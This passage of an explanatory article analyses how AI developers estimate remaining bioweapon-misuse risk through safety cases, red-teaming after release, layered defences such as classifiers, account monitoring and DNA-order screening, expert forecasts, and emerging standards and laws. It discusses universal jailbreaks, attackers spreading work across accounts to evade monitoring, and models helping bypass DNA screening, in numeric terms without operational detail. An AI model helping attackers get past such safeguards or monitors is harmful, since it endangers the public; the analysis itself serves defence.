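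Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices a year each spend 100 days working on an attack, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. Evading the safeguards takes 50 of those days, so novices with the protected model get only as far as they would in 50 days with an unprotected one.

| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
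|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Unprotected model | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Protected model | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2,000 |

The unprotected model adds 4,000 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 1,000, so the safeguards remove three quarters of the added risk. If *T* were 500, the remaining 1,000 would still be too many for the developer to release the model. The estimate also depends heavily on how long attackers are willing to work. Novices willing to work for 150 days would make up the time lost to the safeguards and have the full 0.5% chance of success.

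Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. This is hardest for the number of attempts, which they treat as fixed. Steph Guerra of RAND asks whether a model could also motivate someone to cause harm. If releasing the protected model in the example doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would rise to 4,000 a year and the model's contribution would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, even though the safeguards were just as strong.

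### Keeping the estimate current

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them once the model is public. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after launch and lets it search social media and black markets for attacks, as a real attacker could. If the team's results suggest that risk will pass the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

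To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly but took three months to pass the threshold, because novices needed time to finish their projects. The three months come from example settings, so a developer would have to repeat the simulation with its own estimates. The researchers also assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attackers. A month would be far too slow for an attack that someone could complete within days.

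The developer can also shorten the useful life of a jailbreak. In the example, it retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. A novice who can use only about three answers a day may then get very little from a universal jailbreak before it stops working. A red-teamer could use the same jailbreak to answer the whole set of questions in an afternoon, so during tests the developer also retrains the models after every three successful requests.

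In the written safety case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several of the most important claims, including that the harmful requests are representative and that the estimates of attackers' behaviour are cautious enough. The method therefore still relies on subjective judgements, which reviewers criticised in Anthropic's CB-2 decision. But the developer has to write each one down, so a critic can dispute the number of attempts, for instance, without rejecting the whole argument.

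Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that too much caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. The method is better suited to assessing risk from novices than from the expert teams considered in CB-2, because this kind of case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to enable serious harm.

### Linked failures and other models

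A simpler calculation shows two ways in which a developer could badly underestimate the risk that remains. The numbers are again invented. If 10% of attackers find a jailbreak and 30% of those escape the monitoring of their accounts, then 3% get through:

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

The 30% may be accurate for attackers in general but too low for those who can find a jailbreak. They are probably better than average at hiding, for example by spreading their work over several accounts. If 80% of them escape monitoring, 8% of all attackers get through, nearly three times the estimate based on 30%. Multiplying the two averages can therefore give the wrong answer even if the developer measured each layer correctly. To avoid this, the developer needs to test monitoring against the people who defeated the classifiers.

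Attackers can also go elsewhere. If half of them use an unprotected open-weight model instead, and 8% of the other half defeat the hosted model's safeguards, 54% still get help:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.54

The hosted model's developer can now do little to reduce the total share of attackers who get help. Halving the share who find a jailbreak, from 10% to 5%, would lower that total only from 54% to 52%.

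However, this calculation assumes that both models are equally helpful. If the open-weight model provides half as much help as the hosted one, the attackers together get 29% of the help they would have had from an unprotected hosted model (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.08). The value of the hosted model's safeguards therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in biology, which nobody has measured well.

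Substitution also affects what a developer should subtract in its safety case. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a company only has to stop its model from adding to the help available from open-weight, weakly protected and stolen models. This standard is reasonable for judging one company's decision, but it has the same weakness as comparing each open-weight release with its rivals, so governments also need an estimate of the total risk.

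### What experts and forecasters expect

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a rare catastrophe directly, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then in various scenarios.

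| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections on AI models and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the protections remove about nine tenths of the increase. The respondents had to assume that frontier models must have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that major economies require companies selling synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders. These measures go well beyond better refusals and classifiers. Capable open-weight models are already public, so the 0.4% does not describe what developers of hosted models can achieve by themselves.

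The respondents also greatly underestimated the pace of AI. Most thought that a model would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implies that the yearly risk had risen to about 1.5%.

There is some reason not to take it that literally. A forecaster who expects a result in the 2030s, asked to imagine it by early 2026, may picture a world in which AI has advanced quickly in every respect and so raise the estimate. After learning that o3 had passed the test, the same forecaster might instead decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

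Medians also don't show how much individual experts disagreed. Nor do the 95% confidence intervals in the institute's chart of the capability scenarios, which show only how precisely the survey estimated the median. A median of 1.5% could come from a group that mostly agrees or from one in which some people say 0.01% and others say 10%, and the second group would be a much weaker basis for a decision.

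Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help show which estimate is right. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of a decade without one would be about 86%. If it were 0.3% a year, the chance would be 97%.

Researchers can check forecasts of smaller events, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of the Active Site laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. Their answers also became notably closer after they saw each other's forecasts. They may have learned from better arguments, or they may only have moved towards the middle of the group.

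The same forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expect obstacles outside the laboratory tasks to stop many of the people who gain the ability to do the lab work. In their view, a developer that multiplied the risk of an attack by five after such a result would overstate it considerably.

An accurate probability would not be enough for a safety case that limits expected deaths, because expected deaths also depend on how many people each epidemic kills, and the survey groups together all epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The rise in probability from 0.3% to 1.5% means 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 360,000 more if each kills 30 million.

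### Protections outside the model

Many of the nine measures in RAND's August 2026 strategy do not depend on a chatbot's output. Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that her team focused on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, a far higher threshold than the 100,000 deaths used in the forecasting survey.

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
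| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models; managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Keep materials from attackers | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers for biological precursors |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models; sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning; tracing an attack to its source; rapid response to outbreaks |

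The deterrence measures matter most against states, which Guerra does not expect model safeguards to slow down. A state might hold back if it expected others to detect the attack early and identify the attacker. Rapid response also works against natural outbreaks, so it would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small. The bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks likewise considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled attacks.

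Screening DNA orders is probably the outside measure that most directly complements model safeguards. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes how such a company can check the ordered sequence and the customer's identity, stop a dangerous order before it ships and report suspicious buyers to the police. These checks apply whether the buyer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

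In the earlier example, 54% of attackers got help from some model. If all of them had to order DNA and screening stopped 90% of them, 5.4% of the original attackers would remain. That is a much larger reduction than the one from halving successful jailbreaks, which lowered the total by two percentage points.

But screening and model safeguards can fail together, because a model may help an attacker evade screening. Guerra lists help with bypassing biosecurity controls among the main dangers of AI in biology, and SecureBio lists ways to evade DNA screening among the topics that models should refuse to discuss with almost anyone. If a model's advice reduced the share of orders that screening stops from 90% to 50%, 27% of the original attackers would get past both layers, five times as many as without the advice.

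Gaps in screening coverage are a more immediate weakness. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describes technical, economic and regulatory differences that leave some countries with much less screening than others. It argues for helping companies improve step by step instead of classing them as compliant or not. This seems sensible for small suppliers that cannot afford a full system, but an attacker needs to find only one supplier with weak checks.

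CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that suppliers cannot rely indefinitely on fixed lists of dangerous sequences, because AI may eventually help people design organisms that are not on any list. CSIS judges that today's most advanced systems are far from able to do this, so improving coverage of known dangers is more urgent for now. But suppliers will also need ways to judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

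Agents raise a similar problem for specialised biology software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating such tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. It also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from public material. A safety case that considers only a chatbot's written answers would miss both risks.

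### Combining weak warning signs

Ambiguous signals from several AI models and several suppliers can form a recognisable pattern when analysed together, according to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's report. No single company can do this analysis, so RAND wants a shared system for exchanging the signals.

Combining warning signs could make attackers much easier to identify. In a hypothetical case, one customer in a million is an attacker, and each of three warning signs appears in half of attackers and 1% of innocent customers. A customer with one sign has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attacker. If the signs are independent, a customer with all three has about a 1 in 9 chance.

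Even then, eight of every nine people the system flagged would be innocent. The signs would also be less independent than in the example, because a virologist may ask detailed questions, order unusual DNA and buy specialised equipment for the same legitimate project. A shared system would therefore need careful human review. It would also have to link people's identities across companies, which would intrude on privacy more than monitoring by a single developer does.

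Restricting data also hinders science. Guerra told Axios that open biological tools and data worry her more than those of drug companies, which are mostly proprietary already. Yet biologists publish data openly because it helps them make discoveries and save lives. Her team proposes restricting only the datasets most prone to misuse, which legitimate scientists could still use. She points to the managed-access systems that already protect the privacy of human genome data. They show that research can continue under such rules, although their vetting serves a different purpose.

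### A common standard for safeguards

Companies report their safeguards in such different ways that outsiders can rarely compare them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for false positives.
2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
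3. Assess the safeguards separately for each major way in which the developer offers the model.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment of the safeguards.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever these programmes relax the restrictions on the model.

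The second recommendation would make red-teaming results much easier to use in a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues, because a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers adds little to the risk. The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of broad thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 tier, for example, covers both a model that only just gives novices significant help and one just short of CB-2, and safeguards adequate for the first may not be adequate for the second.

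GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would indicate whether a product's protections are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. Most current evaluations cover only the model's safeguards, so there is not yet enough evidence to assign these levels with much confidence.

If evaluators average the results, a product with excellent classifiers could get a respectable level even when anyone can bypass them through a badly configured application. Basing the level on the easiest route to harmful help would be safer, though a company with one bad setting might find this harsh.

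*STREAM*, a related standard, covers tests of dangerous capabilities. To develop it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies about how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks.

### What developers publish, and who can check it

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* concluded in 2025 that no developer had published a full safety case. Some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear whether they were always on. A classifier's test results don't measure the risk from conversations that never pass through it.

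The post also raises doubts about whether safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues have to assume in their example that they will. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic allowed them to lower their requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Google DeepMind said its adoption of such protections might depend on what other companies did. These clauses make some sense because attackers can easily switch models, but they mean that another company's decision can invalidate one of the claims supporting a safety case.

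Someone who stole the model could also remove its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues treat it as unlikely that an outsider would be both motivated and able to remove them. But the blog post notes that Anthropic's security standard did not cover insiders who could get access to the systems that process model weights, and argues that hackers could compromise many of those insiders. A safety case for a hosted model therefore needs an estimate of the chance of theft.

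The same author still considers misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly because everyone would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and companies could then withdraw their models. This argument is plausible for crimes that start small and become more common, but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. OpenAI keeps part of its evidence private because the details could help attackers, and RAND has warned more generally that some biosecurity research has scientific value but could also help someone cause significant harm. A working jailbreak or a list of the most useful dangerous questions clearly carries that risk.

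The test questions in a safety case need to be kept secret, but other parts do not. A company could publish its threshold for acceptable harm, the number of attackers it assumes and the delay it thinks its safeguards cause without helping anyone make a weapon. The need for secrecy therefore does not explain why outsiders cannot see how a company gets from its test results to a decision to release.

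Independent evaluators could examine the sensitive parts in confidence. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published its principles for this work, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But this still depends on the developer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders as a success that happened only because one company chose to act responsibly. When doubts arose about Fable 5's safeguards two months later, officials had to improvise.

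The law now requires some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release, requiring outside audits or setting security standards for model weights. The center considers current practice too dependent on voluntary restraint. California passed its own law in 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

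The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, it could not legally compel a company to delay a release if an auditor found the company's case for its biological safeguards inadequate.
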